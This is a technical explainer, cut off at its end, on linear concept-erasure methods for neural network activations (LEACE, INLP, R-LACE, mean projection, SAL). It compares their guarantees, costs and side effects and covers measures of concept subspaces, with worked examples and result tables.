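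2. Pass through the data once, updating the means, Σ_XX and Σ_XZ batch by batch. There is no need to hold all the activations in memory, but, as EleutherAI points out, the fitter's memory grows with d². For an activation of 5,376 numbers, Σ_XX has about 29 million entries, or 231 megabytes in double precision. DetoxAI flattens each layer's output into one vector, and an image layer with 64 channels of 56 by 56 values would then need a covariance matrix with 40 billion entries. Rounding is another hazard. If a coordinate has mean 1,000 and variance 1, subtracting the squared mean from the mean square takes 1,000,000 from 1,000,001, and 32-bit numbers of that size are spaced 0.0625 apart. It is safer to accumulate deviations from a running mean. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* computes all its covariances and erasers in double precision.

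3. Regularise Σ_XX unless there are many times more samples than dimensions. Whitening divides each direction by its standard deviation, so it magnifies any direction whose variance the sample happens to underestimate.

4. Compute W and the projection. Fitting takes on the order of nd² + d³ operations for n samples. With one-hot labels the columns of Σ_XZ sum to zero, so at least one singular value of WΣ_XZ (a measure of its strength along one direction) should be exactly zero. Rounding makes it slightly positive, and code without a tolerance will remove a meaningless extra direction. A tolerance that is too high has the opposite effect, leaving a weak part of the concept in place.

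5. Apply the map, including its constant. Leaving out E[X] doesn't spoil guardedness, but it moves the mean. If 10 were added to every X₂ in the four-point example, P alone would still send each point to (x₁, x₁), and the mean squared change would be 101 instead of 1. A finished eraser needs only a few vectors of length d, so applying it is cheap. DetoxAI attaches it to a layer with a hook, a function that intercepts the layer's output and passes on the edited version. (Erasing at several layers raises a further problem, because each edit changes the inputs to the next layer.)

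6. Check the result on data that played no part in the fitting. A probe on the fitting data is still worth running as a test of the code. EleutherAI's example requires the largest weight in a logistic regression to exceed 0.1 before erasure and to be below 0.0001 afterwards.

Applying the eraser can also make activations longer, as when LEACE sends (1, 0) to (1, 1). The variance can't rise in any direction on the fitting distribution, because the covariance after the edit equals Σ_XX minus the covariance of the change. The variance can rise on other inputs, and later layers may then receive activations larger than those they were trained on. One remedy is to average P with the orthogonal projection. The average still satisfies the erasure condition.

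### When samples are few

A bad estimate of Σ_XX makes the edit larger than necessary but doesn't break the guarantee on the fitting data. The rank-one formula sends σ to zero whatever invertible matrix is used for Σ, because P σ = σ − σ(σᵀΣ⁻¹σ)/(σᵀΣ⁻¹σ) = 0. If the estimate of Σ_XZ is bad, however, the eraser removes the wrong direction and the concept leaks on new data.

How much class information a fitted eraser leaves behind depends mainly on d/n, the ratio of dimensions to samples. In whitened coordinates, with a fraction p of the samples in one class, each coordinate of the estimated mean difference has a sampling variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)), which is 4/n when the classes are balanced. The total squared error over d coordinates is then about 4d/n. Because the eraser removes the estimated direction instead of the true one, nearly all of this error remains as a real difference between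 the class means. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* derives the same scaling with d/n and finds that the remaining difference does not depend on the strength of the original signal, provided that signal was large compared with the error.

For 768 dimensions and 5,000 balanced samples, the remaining difference is about 0.78 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, an attacker with enough data to find the direction could reach an AUROC of about 0.71. With 93,000 samples, the difference falls to 0.18 standard deviations and the AUROC to 0.55. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* used fitting sets of roughly that size to erase attributes such as smiling from 768-number representations of celebrity photographs. Its linear attackers, trained on photographs of other people and tested on a third group, reached an average AUROC of 0.538 to 0.554 across four image models. The classes were often unbalanced,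 which makes the error larger. A class that makes up 1% of the data gives a squared error about 25 times that of a balanced one.

If the activations to be edited already exist and have labels, the eraser can be fitted directly to them, and the guarantee then holds exactly for those activations. Otherwise, the only way to improve a poor estimate of Σ_XZ is to use more data, especially from the rarer class.

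Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, regularise Σ_XX by adding a constant λ to every variance on its diagonal before whitening. They set λ to ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average variance, where ρ is a coefficient between 0 and 1 estimated from the sample by Oracle Approximating Shrinkage. More data give a smaller ρ. They leave the cross-covariance unchanged because whitening doesn't invert it.

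In the four-point example, adding λ makes the eraser replace x₂ with x₁/(1 + λ). At λ = 0 this is LEACE, and as λ grows it approaches the orthogonal projection, which needs no estimate of Σ_XX. At λ = 1, the mean squared change is 1.25. Regularising thus makes the map more stable, but it changes the data more than LEACE's oblique projection does, though less than the orthogonal projection.

Another approach drops the directions with the least variance and whitens only the rest. This is riskier because if part of σ lies in the dropped directions, the eraser leaves that part unchanged and linear leakage remains even on the fitting data.

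Using the pseudoinverse without regularising does not work well when there are fewer samples than dimensions. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) considers n samples whose centred activations span n − 1 dimensions, the maximum possible. Whitening then places every pair of samples the same distance apart, regardless of the data, and a linear score can fit any labelling of them perfectly. LEACE will appear to work very well on these samples, with zero leakage and a very small change to the activations, but the score that determines how far to move a new activation will be mostly noise.

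### Using labels or nonlinear predictions

LEACE decides how much to subtract from x by predicting the label linearly. A better prediction allows a smaller edit. If ẑ stands for a prediction of Z, and Σ_ẑẑ for its covariance matrix, then LEACE has the form

r(x) = x − Σ_XZ Σ_ẑẑ⁺ (ẑ − E[Z]),

where ẑ is the best linear prediction of Z from x. Two extensions from EleutherAI replace ẑ with something more accurate.

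Oracle LEACE uses the true label, which gives

X − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (Z − E[Z]).

This is what remains of X after regressing it on Z, shifted to keep its mean. With two classes, it shifts all the points in a class by the same vector, and if the classes are equally common, each moves half the distance between their means. The proof treats each coordinate of X separately. If the inner product of two random variables ξ and ζ is defined as E[ξζ], zero covariance means that their centred versions are orthogonal. The closest version of a coordinate that has zero covariance with the labels is therefore found by subtracting its orthogonal projection onto the centred labels, which is the part that regression predicts from them.

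Free-form LEACE doesn't take the label as input, but its edit can be any function of x. The best choice for ẑ is f(x) = E[Z | X = x], the expected label given the activation. Anything computed from X alone has the same covariance with Z as with f(X), so EleutherAI can reuse the oracle proof with f(X) in place of the label.

The gender example from the first section, with class means at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), shows the differences. The free-form figure below assumes that each group is normally distributed with the same covariance matrix.

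| Eraser | What it uses | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | Class means | 3 |
| LEACE | Best linear prediction of the label | 2 |
| Free-form LEACE | Best prediction of any kind | about 1.8 |
| Oracle LEACE | The label itself | 1 |

For two classes, the LEACE change equals the oracle change divided by the share of the label's variance that a linear regression explains. That share is one half here. In the four-point example, a linear function predicts the label perfectly, so all three versions of LEACE give (X₁, X₁).

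A serious drawback of oracle LEACE is that it can add information about the concept. In the gender example, it moves a woman's activation at (3, 4) to (2, 4), but a man's at the same point to (4, 4). Or suppose a coordinate takes only whole-number values and the means of two equally common classes differ by 0.6. Oracle LEACE shifts one class up by 0.3 and the other down by 0.3, so the digits after the decimal point then identify every label. A nonlinear classifier can use these digits, though a linear one can't. In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that networks trained from scratch on oracle-erased data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI suggests using the method only on the activations of frozen models, which can't learn to use the added information. LEACE and its free-form version can't add information about the concept, because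 their output depends on the activation alone.

The free-form version requires estimating f, which is difficult, especially in high dimensions. EleutherAI suggests training a neural network to do it and demonstrates the eraser on a toy problem where f is known exactly. An inaccurate f can leave some covariance with the label, so the guarantee depends on the network's accuracy. LEACE leaves no such covariance on the data used to fit it. None of the three erasers guarantees protection against nonlinear classifiers, except in special cases. For example, if two classes are normally distributed with equal covariances, making their means equal makes their distributions identical. Avitan and colleagues note that a nonlinear probe can exploit differences in covariance between classes that LEACE leaves behind.

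### Continuous concepts

When the concept is a single quantity, such as age, the rank-one formula applies unchanged, with σ as the covariance between each activation coordinate and age. The formula accounts only for linear trends. If activations along some direction are high for both the young and the old and low in between, their covariance with age may be zero, and LEACE will leave them unchanged. Adding age squared as a second column of Z would capture this pattern but could remove one more direction.

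A concept that consists of many quantities can require removing far more directions. Tello Ayala and colleagues work with two representations of the same patient, one computed from raw data, such as an X-ray image of the heart's arteries, and the other from what experts extract from that data, such as an outline of the vessels. To find what the raw representation adds, they could treat the expert representation as Z and erase it from the raw one. But if Σ_XZ has rank d, only the zero matrix satisfies P Σ_XZ = 0, so the eraser replaces every activation with the mean.

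They illustrate the problem with four independent factors in the raw representation, whose correlations with their expert counterparts are 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. Exact erasure deletes all four, although the expert view captures little of the last two. Their method whitens both representations and removes only the directions whose correlation reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it deletes the first two factors and keeps the others, which can then be studied. The result is not linearly guarded, because a linear predictor can still recover part of Z.

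## Choosing between linear erasers

The four main alternatives to LEACE among linear erasers are iterative nullspace projection (INLP), R-LACE, mean projection and spectral attribute removal (SAL). All four remove directions by orthogonal projection, but they choose the directions differently, and this choice determines whether a linear classifier can still predict the concept afterwards.

### Iterative nullspace projection

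INLP, the method from *Null It Out*, erases a concept by repeated projection. Each round trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then projects every activation onto the null space of the classifier's weights, so that classifier can no longer predict the concept. The next round trains a new classifier on the projected activations, and the rounds continue until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common class. When the concept has two classes, each round removes one direction. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds on word vectors and 300 on BERT's activations for biographies.

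INLP needs so many rounds because, as in the four-point example, a classifier's weights generally point in a different direction from σ, the direction in which the class means differ. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) prove this for least-squares regression in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, where the first round removes Σ⁻¹σ instead of σ. If the angle between these two directions is θ, that round leaves 1 − cos²θ of the squared distance between the class means, which is 97% at 80 degrees. On BERT's activations, one round lowered a linear gender classifier's accuracy only from 99.3% to 99.0%.

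Many INLP experiments use support vector machines, which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) points out that such a boundary depends mostly on points at the edges of the two classes. Most of the data therefore doesn't affect which direction INLP removes, although all of it affects the class means.

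INLP's rounds add up to a large edit. In the *LEACE* paper's test of removing part of speech from BERT, 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions and still left the concept readable, while the LEACE method deleted 17.

### How INLP damages other features

INLP can also damage unrelated features in its first round. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove this under conditions that should favour the method. They assume that some coordinates of the activation encode only the concept and the others only the main task, and that the concept coordinates alone separate the two concept classes perfectly. The classifier maximises its margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest points.

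The task coordinates need to correlate with the concept only among the points nearest the classifier's boundary. A small weight on them then moves these points away from the boundary, which widens the margin. The best classifier therefore uses the task coordinates even though they don't improve its accuracy.

INLP can make a fair profession classifier unfair if the gender classifier whose weights it projects out also relies on profession, because the projection then mixes the two kinds of information. Suppose the first coordinate encodes profession and the second gender, and the gender classifier's weights are (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). The projection moves two people with the same profession from (1, 2) and (1, −2) to (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6, −1.2). A profession classifier that uses only the sign of the first coordinate gave both people the same label before the projection, but now gives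 them different labels because of their gender.

Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds can't undo this mixing and that enough rounds can reduce the activations to zero. In their experiments on four datasets, the damage grew with the correlation between concept and task until the main classifier was guessing at random. The result also weakens the evidence from amnesic probing experiments that use INLP, because a drop in the model's performance may come from the mixing rather than from reliance on the concept.

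Methods based on class means avoid only part of this problem. Mean projection and LEACE leave the profession coordinate unchanged if it has no covariance with gender across the whole dataset, because σ then has no component along it. If the two are correlated across the dataset, σ has such a component, and both methods also alter profession information.

### R-LACE

R-LACE treats erasure as a game. One player trains a linear classifier with weights θ to predict the concept. The other chooses an orthogonal projection P that hides a fixed number of directions from it. With ℓ as the classifier's loss, they solve

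min over θ, max over P, of Σ ℓ(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ).

The search for a projection is hard because the average of two projections is not usually a projection. R-LACE therefore also allows matrices that only partly remove a direction. These are symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. R-LACE alternates between a gradient step that improves the classifier and one that changes the matrix P to make the classifier worse, then replaces P with the nearest permitted matrix.

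Ravfogel and colleagues tested R-LACE on BERT's activations for biographies, refitting a linear classifier to predict profession after each edit. Always guessing the more common gender would be correct 53.5% of the time.

| Edit | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% |
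| R-LACE, 100 directions | 52.8% | 77.3% |

INLP did far more damage than R-LACE even when both removed 100 directions, so the number of directions removed is not a good measure of damage on its own.

For two classes, the theory of guardedness gives the exact projection that R-LACE approximates through training. Under cross-entropy, the best classifier does worst exactly when P sends σ to zero, so a projection that removes a single direction must remove σ. This projection can be computed directly from the two class means.

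### Mean projection and SAL

Mean projection takes the difference between the two class means, w = μ₁ − μ₀, and replaces each activation x with x − (x·w)w/‖w‖². This sends w to zero, so the means coincide and the activations are linearly guarded. With three classes there are two differences to remove. If they aren't at right angles, projecting out one and then the other leaves part of the second in place, so the second has to be recomputed after the first projection.

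SAL handles any number of classes at once. It applies a singular value decomposition to the cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ to find perpendicular directions in activation space, ordered by how strongly they covary with the labels, and deletes the top ones. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, stop when the next direction's singular value is smaller than the largest one by a chosen factor, which can leave some covariance behind. *LEACE* proves guardedness for "full-rank SAL", which deletes as many directions as Σ_XZ has rank. Those directions span the columns of Σ_XZ, so the projection P that deletes them satisfies P Σ_XZ = 0. When a binary label is coded as a single number, SAL and mean projection are the same method.

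In the word-vector experiment of Shao and colleagues, deleting one direction did not affect a linear gender classifier, and deleting a second lowered its accuracy to 50.2%. One direction should be enough for two classes. The second was probably needed because the vectors had not been centred. Without centring, the columns of the matrix are multiples of the class means, and its strongest direction can point towards the overall mean instead of the difference between the classes. Subtracting the overall mean first avoids wasting a direction.

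One accurate projection disturbs the data much less than many inaccurate ones. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that mean projection lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on male and female words to 50.6% in a single step, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach 50.5%. They also compared the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words before and after erasure. Mean projection changed 8 of the 120 neighbours, while 35 rounds of INLP changed 43.

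Mean projection and full-rank SAL still move activations further than LEACE does, because they also delete the part that can be predicted from the perpendicular directions, which LEACE keeps. For two classes, let R² be the share of the variance along σ that a linear regression on the perpendicular directions explains. The mean squared change under LEACE is 1 − R² times the change under mean projection. In the two-coordinate gender example from the first section, R² is one third, and the mean squared change is 2 under LEACE and 3 under mean projection. If R² were 0.9, the mean squared change under LEACE would be a tenth of that under mean projection.

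Outliers can pull a mean away from most of its class. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore also propose using the Tukey median, a central point chosen so that every plane through it has many points on both sides. They prove that any linear classifier must then make a minimum number of errors, but this minimum is only 7 in 10,000 with 5,000 points in each class and 768 dimensions. They also show that for some datasets no single projection can force many more. They recommend the mean because the Tukey median takes a lot of computation in high dimensions.

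### Gender in BERT's biographies

*LEACE* also compared erasers on BERT's final-layer activations for a special token at the start of each biography. INLP and R-LACE were each run at eight settings, removing from 1 to 100 directions, while LEACE removed one. After each edit, the paper used logistic regression to test whether gender could still be recovered, and measured the mean squared distance between the edited and original activations.

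Only LEACE reduced gender prediction to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster because it needs no gradient-based training.

The comparison did not include mean projection or full-rank SAL, which would also reach chance on the data they were fitted to, so it does not directly measure the benefit of an oblique projection. That benefit was probably small on this dataset, since R-LACE searches for the same orthogonal projection as those two methods and its results were close to LEACE's.

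The fairness results in the first section come from the second part of the test. The gap reported there is the true-positive-rate gap, calculated as a root mean square over all professions. LEACE lowered it from 0.198 to 0.084, and the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392. Refitting the profession classifier then raised the gap to 0.158.

About two thirds of the improvement in fairness therefore disappeared, while accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points. Much of the original improvement came from pairing edited activations with a classifier trained on unedited ones. A linear classifier could still use the edited activations to treat men and women in the same profession differently.

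Linear guardedness doesn't prevent this, and sometimes makes such differences unavoidable. Suppose half the people in a dataset are nurses, 80% of them women, and half are surgeons, 20% of them women. A linear score that averages 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, regardless of gender, averages 0.6 for women and −0.6 for men. Guardedness rules out this score because it requires women and men to have equal averages. Lowering the score by 0.6 for every woman and raising it by 0.6 for every man equalizes the averages and still separates the professions, but female nurses then average 0.4 and male nurses 1.6. When professions differ in their gender balance, no linear score on guarded activations can both separate them on average and have equal averages for men and women within each profession.

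In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues tried to remove gender within professions by training each INLP classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. After they retrained the profession classifier, the gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy also fell, from 80.9% to 75.2%. Haghighatkhah and colleagues instead removed the difference between men's and women's means within each of the 28 professions, which cut the gap by 52% and left accuracy at 75.2%. A more lasting reduction in the gap thus seems to lower accuracy by several points.

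### Whether the smallest edit does the least damage

LEACE minimises the mean squared change in every direction, so it also minimises the mean squared change in every score that a frozen linear classifier computes. But users usually care about correct decisions, and a small change in a score can affect a decision when a larger one does not. If a classifier's threshold is zero, lowering a score from 0.1 to −0.1 reverses the decision, while lowering a score from 5 to 1 leaves it the same, although the squared change is 400 times as large. The mean squared change can also be small even if the scores for a small group of inputs change a lot.

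Squared distance also doesn't reflect which information the user needs. Some erasers make larger edits to protect a specified task. The difference in edit size between mean projection and LEACE doesn't matter if someone refits an unregularised linear model afterwards.

Experiments also show that a larger edit does not always make word vectors less useful. On SimLex-999, a test of how well similarities between word vectors match human judgements, 35 rounds of INLP to remove gender raised the correlation from 0.373 to 0.489. Most of the gain came from deleting dimensions, regardless of what they encoded. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got an average of 0.447 from random projections alone, and 0.478 from one mean projection followed by 34 random ones.

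*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* reports a larger benefit from changing the activations before erasure. Its method separates the unwanted concept from task-relevant information, then applies an existing eraser. This raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by an average of 21.89 percentage points, with about the same leakage. The gain came from reorganising the activations, which a search for the smallest edit would not do.

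Removing even one direction can visibly damage the rest of an image. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied R-LACE to the pixels of face photographs, removing one direction was enough to stop a linear classifier from detecting glasses, but the edit did this by drawing something like sunglasses on every face.

### The case for difference-in-means edits

Nora Belrose of EleutherAI gives a different reason to use the difference between class means, here called δ. The argument concerns steering, which means adding a multiple of some direction to an activation to strengthen or weaken a concept. It allows for unreliable labels: labels for truth, for example, may reflect human misconceptions, and the model may rely on a related concept that doesn't quite match them.

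Suppose the model's own concept corresponds to an unknown linear score, βᵀx + α. The only other assumption is that this score predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess, under a convex loss that rewards higher scores for the positive class and lower scores for the negative one. Then βᵀδ is positive. Otherwise, the score would average at least as high in the negative class as in the positive one, and by Jensen's inequality a constant would do at least as well. Adding δ therefore always raises the model's score.

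Only positive multiples of δ have this guarantee, because the part of β perpendicular to δ can be arbitrarily large. If δ is horizontal and β is (1, −10), adding (1, 0) raises the score by 1, but adding (0.8, 0.6) lowers it by 5.2. This makes δ the best choice in the worst case. The guarantee covers only the sign of the effect, and the effect may be tiny because β's component along δ can be arbitrarily small. The guarantee also requires the model to use the concept linearly.

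Oracle LEACE also moves activations along δ. EleutherAI shows that it adds (p − Z)δ to each activation, where Z is the input's label (0 or 1) and p is the share of inputs labelled 1. If p is 0.2, the activations of inputs labelled 1 move by −0.8δ and the others by 0.2δ.

Difference-in-means edits also have two practical advantages. First, they tolerate random labelling errors. If such errors flip a tenth of the labels in two equally common classes, the expected difference between the means shrinks to 0.8δ but keeps its direction. LEACE shares this advantage, and systematic errors can distort both kinds of edit. Second, difference-in-means edits need only two averages, whereas LEACE has to estimate a covariance matrix, which has 295,296 distinct entries for an activation of 768 numbers. A difference-in-means edit is therefore better for steering with doubtful labels, and mean projection is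 better for erasing a binary concept when samples are scarce. LEACE is better when there is plenty of data and a frozen network will process the edited activations.

In the table, c is the number of classes and d the number of dimensions. The guarantees apply to the data used for fitting.

| Method | Linear guardedness | Directions removed | Cost | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Not guaranteed | At least one per round, often dozens or hundreds | One or more classifiers per round | Reproducing older experiments |
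| R-LACE | Approximate | Set in advance; one was enough for gender | Gradient-based training | Comparing with earlier work |
| Full-rank SAL | Yes | Up to c − 1 | Decomposing a d-by-c matrix | Several classes, few samples |
| Mean projection | Yes | One for two classes | Class means | Two classes with few samples, or a linear model that will be refitted |
| LEACE | Yes | Up to c − 1 | Estimating and decomposing a d-by-d matrix | Frozen networks, plenty of data |
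| Difference-in-means shift | Only with the true label of every input | None | Class means | Steering with doubtful labels |

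## How many dimensions a concept occupies

Researchers call a concept low-rank for two reasons that are easy to confuse. One is that with k classes, the cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ has rank at most k − 1, so LEACE never needs to remove more than k − 1 directions, whatever network produced the activations. The other is an empirical claim about a particular network, that a small subspace holds nearly all the usable information about the concept and the rest of the activation holds very little. The rank bound follows from the labels alone, so it is not evidence for the empirical claim.

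### What the rank bound leaves open

Suppose the four seasons are equally common in the inputs and a network places them on a circle, with spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). The number of directions LEACE removes depends on the labels chosen for the inputs.

| Labels | Class means | Bound (k − 1) | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four seasons | The four points | 3 | 2 |
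| Spring and summer against autumn and winter | (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| Spring and autumn against summer and winter | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The activations are the same in every row. In the last row, the class means already coincide, so LEACE changes nothing and its eraser has rank zero. The concept still occupies two dimensions, and a classifier that compares x² with y² always predicts it correctly.

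The eraser can also have a positive rank when there is no concept. If someone labels 1,000 activations by tossing a coin, the means of the two groups will differ slightly by chance, so LEACE will remove one direction. No linear classifier trained on the edited activations with a convex loss will then beat a constant guess.

Linear tests on the fitting data also can't show whether a concept is compact. With k classes, the best least-squares prediction of the labels is Σ_XZᵀ Σ_XX⁻¹ x plus a constant, which contains at most k − 1 independent scores. Those scores hold everything a least-squares probe can use, and removing the directions spanned by the columns of Σ_XZ leaves nothing for any linear classifier. Both facts hold for any activations and any labels, so an empirical test of compactness has to involve new inputs, new classes, nonlinear classifiers or the network's own behaviour.

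In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) examined how an eraser's rank depends on its labels. They worked with document embeddings, in which a single vector represents a whole text, and erased each document's language or source so that texts on the same subject would lie closer together. Some erasers used the true labels, and others used groups found by k-means, an algorithm that sorts vectors into K clusters without any labels. They measured the rank of 900 fitted erasers of several kinds. LEACE removed exactly one direction fewer than the number of true classes or clusters, for all six values of K tested.

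One collection contains summaries of 2,784 Swiss court decisions, each in German, French and Italian. LEACE removes two directions when all three languages are included, because the mean embeddings of three languages can differ in at most two directions, and it removes one when only two languages are included. Removing two directions from the 384-dimensional embeddings lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for language on new documents from 0.999 to 0.577. A small neural network still reached 0.923, so language clearly occupies more than two dimensions of these embeddings.

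A concept can also have the same rank in networks with quite different geometry. Kiepura and colleagues compared two embedding models on US Supreme Court case summaries from three sources. With three sources, LEACE can remove at most two directions. In one model, the two directions with the most variance captured 87% of the subspace in which the sources' means differ, compared with 27% in the other model.

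For a concept with many coordinates, the bound may not limit how many dimensions LEACE erases. In the four-factor example from Tello Ayala and colleagues, Σ_XZ has full rank, so LEACE deletes all four factors, including the two whose correlation with the expert representation is only 0.3. The expert representation accounts for 9% of the variance in each of those two factors, so subtracting a regression on it would have left the other 91% recoverable. A weak correlation adds as much to the rank as a perfect one, so rank doesn't measure how strongly a concept is present.

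### Four measures for a concept subspace

Testing compactness properly requires checking both inside and outside the subspace, and checking other concepts as well. Naowarat and colleagues, at the University of Edinburgh, propose four measures, each the accuracy or error rate of a linear probe.

| Measure | Definition | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy for the concept inside the subspace | Equal to accuracy on the full activation |
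| Leakage | Accuracy for the concept after deleting the subspace | Equal to guessing the most common class |
| Purity | Error for another concept inside the subspace | Equal to the error from guessing |
| Interference | Error for another concept after deleting the subspace | Equal to error on the full activation |

A subspace contains the concept if retention is high and leakage is low, and it is disentangled from the other concept if purity is high and interference is low. Interference is a form of what the erasure literature calls collateral damage. Purity and interference mean little when retention is low, because a subspace that holds nothing useful always scores well on both. Such a subspace scores well on leakage only if the full activation holds nothing useful either.

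To avoid results that hold by construction, Naowarat and colleagues fit each subspace on one set of data, train the probes on a second and test them on a third. They compare five ways of finding a subspace:

- Logistic regression uses the weight vectors of a linear probe.
- Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses the directions that best separate the class means relative to the spread within classes.
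- Centroid analysis uses the span of the class means.
- The covariance method is full-rank SAL, which uses the span of Σ_XZ.
- LEACE deletes the same span obliquely.

The text experiments use BERT's activations for biographies, each labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. The speech experiments use HuBERT, a speech model with 768 numbers per time step, and cover 39 phones (speech sounds) and 40 speakers. Each pair of numbers in the table is retention followed by leakage, in per cent.

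| Subspace | Gender | Profession | Phones | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.3 / 99.1 | 53.4 / 74.3 | 57.9 / 87.6 | 7.5 / 77.4 |
| Logistic regression | 99.3 / 98.7 | 77.7 / 63.8 | 87.0 / 85.6 | 47.3 / 63.0 |
| LDA | 99.3 / 99.0 | 76.0 / 63.0 | 82.5 / 86.0 | 48.8 / 63.6 |
| Centroids | 99.2 / 58.2 | 72.2 / 29.8 | 76.6 / 29.6 | 18.1 / 54.3 |
| Covariance | 99.1 / 58.6 | 72.0 / 30.0 | 76.6 / 29.6 | 18.0 / 54.4 |
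| LEACE | 99.3 / 58.6 | 76.0 / 30.0 | 82.6 / 29.6 | 48.9 / 54.4 |
| Full activation (accuracy) | 99.1 | 74.7 | 87.8 | 79.9 |
| Most common class (accuracy) | 53.5 | 30.0 | 7.8 | 2.7 |

Logistic regression and LEACE find different gender subspaces, and a probe can read gender from either with 99.3% accuracy. Accuracy is still 98.7% after deleting the logistic regression subspace, but falls to 58.6% after deleting the LEACE subspace. BERT therefore encodes gender redundantly, with no single "gender direction" that a probe must use to find it. This matters for studies that fit a probe and then describe the geometry of its weights, because another subspace with equally good retention might have a different geometry. Naowarat and colleagues argue that conclusions about geometry are reasonable only if leakage is also low.

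LEACE's retention is within 0.1 points of LDA's for every concept, and its leakage equals that of the covariance method. This is because LEACE measures the concept along Σ_XX⁻¹Σ_XZ, which spans the same directions as LDA, and deletes it along Σ_XZ, as the covariance method does. Anyone who reports a "LEACE subspace" should say which of these two subspaces they mean.

The profession subspaces overlap heavily with gender. A probe can identify gender inside the covariance method's profession subspace with 0.8% error. Deleting LEACE's profession subspace raises the error for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%, while deleting its gender direction raises the error for profession from 25.3% to 26.5%. This is partly because the profession subspace has 27 dimensions and the gender subspace has one. So if erasing a binary concept barely affects another concept, that is weak evidence that the network keeps the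 two apart.

Naowarat and colleagues repeated the test on a BERT model fine-tuned to predict professions. A random subspace the same size as the profession subspace gave 84.1% accuracy for profession, the same as the full activation, and deleting that random subspace left accuracy at 84.2%. When a network encodes a concept this redundantly, high accuracy from a few dimensions doesn't show that those dimensions are special.

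### When new classes keep appearing

Unlike phones, speakers don't come from a fixed list. The speaker subspaces in the table did badly because they were fitted to 40 people and the probes had to identify 40 others. When Naowarat and colleagues instead fitted LEACE to the people the probes had to identify, both containment and disentanglement were close to ideal. The subspace for any 40 people has at most 39 dimensions, but a different 40 people need a different subspace.

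Fitting to more people helps only if the subspace can also grow. With 1,172 speakers, the bound of k − 1 allows a subspace of up to 1,171 dimensions. The activation has only 768, so an exact eraser could delete all of it. The experiments therefore limited the subspace to a set number of directions and varied that number.

| Directions | Speaker accuracy inside | Speaker accuracy after deletion | Phone error inside | Phone error after deletion |
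|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9% | 39.7% | 89.0% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 70.2% | 23.8% | 83.9% | 12.6% |
| 300 | 75.6% | 11.3% | 60.5% | 14.0% |
| 500 | 77.4% | 6.9% | 30.2% | 17.1% |
| 700 | 79.0% | 3.7% | 13.9% | 36.6% |

Containment keeps improving down the table, with no obvious place to stop. Deleting 300 directions lowers speaker accuracy from about 80% to 11.3% and raises the phone error by only 1.8 points, which might be a good trade-off for someone who wants to hide voices. But 300 directions are 39% of the activation's dimensions, and they also hold a good deal of phonetic information. Naowarat and colleagues expect the same difficulty with faces and with the world's languages, where any sample of labels leaves out most classes.

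### Readable subspaces and used subspaces in language models

All of these measurements concern what a probe can read. Showing that a network uses the information requires changing the activations as it runs.

*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) studied readability in Llama-2-7B, a language model with 4,096 numbers per token. Earlier work had identified attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that copy a word's meaning, and others that copy its exact spelling. Each head has a matrix that determines what it copies. Feucht and colleagues summed these matrices for the 80 strongest meaning-copying heads, multiplied word activations by the sum, and tested arithmetic such as Athens − Greece + China. The word nearest to the result was correct 80% of the time, compared with 47% for unmodified activations. The equivalent sum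 for spelling-copying heads worked better on changes of form, such as "code" to "coding".

Both sums have full rank, so neither strictly defines a smaller subspace. Feucht and colleagues then kept only the strongest 256 dimensions and lost no accuracy on the tasks they had selected. They compared their matrices with the sum for all heads, but not with random subspaces of rank 256, and they didn't alter the model's activations as it ran. Their experiment shows that meaning can be read from 256 dimensions. The matrices come from heads that copy words, so the model plausibly uses the same information, but this experiment didn't test that.

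The causal experiments rely on patching, which copies part of an activation from one run of the model into another. If P projects onto the subspace, the patched activation is

h_corrupted + P(h_clean − h_corrupted).

Everything outside the subspace stays as it was in the corrupted run, so any recovery must come from the patched part.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, applied this to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They gave Llama-3-8B twelve examples of one of 34 relations, such as country and capital, and then a new query. They also used corrupted prompts, in which the examples no longer followed a consistent relation. To find the subspace, they computed the cross-covariance between activations at layer 30 and the vectors the model uses to score the correct answer words. Capturing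 98% of the cross-covariance's total squared strength took 73 of 4,096 dimensions.

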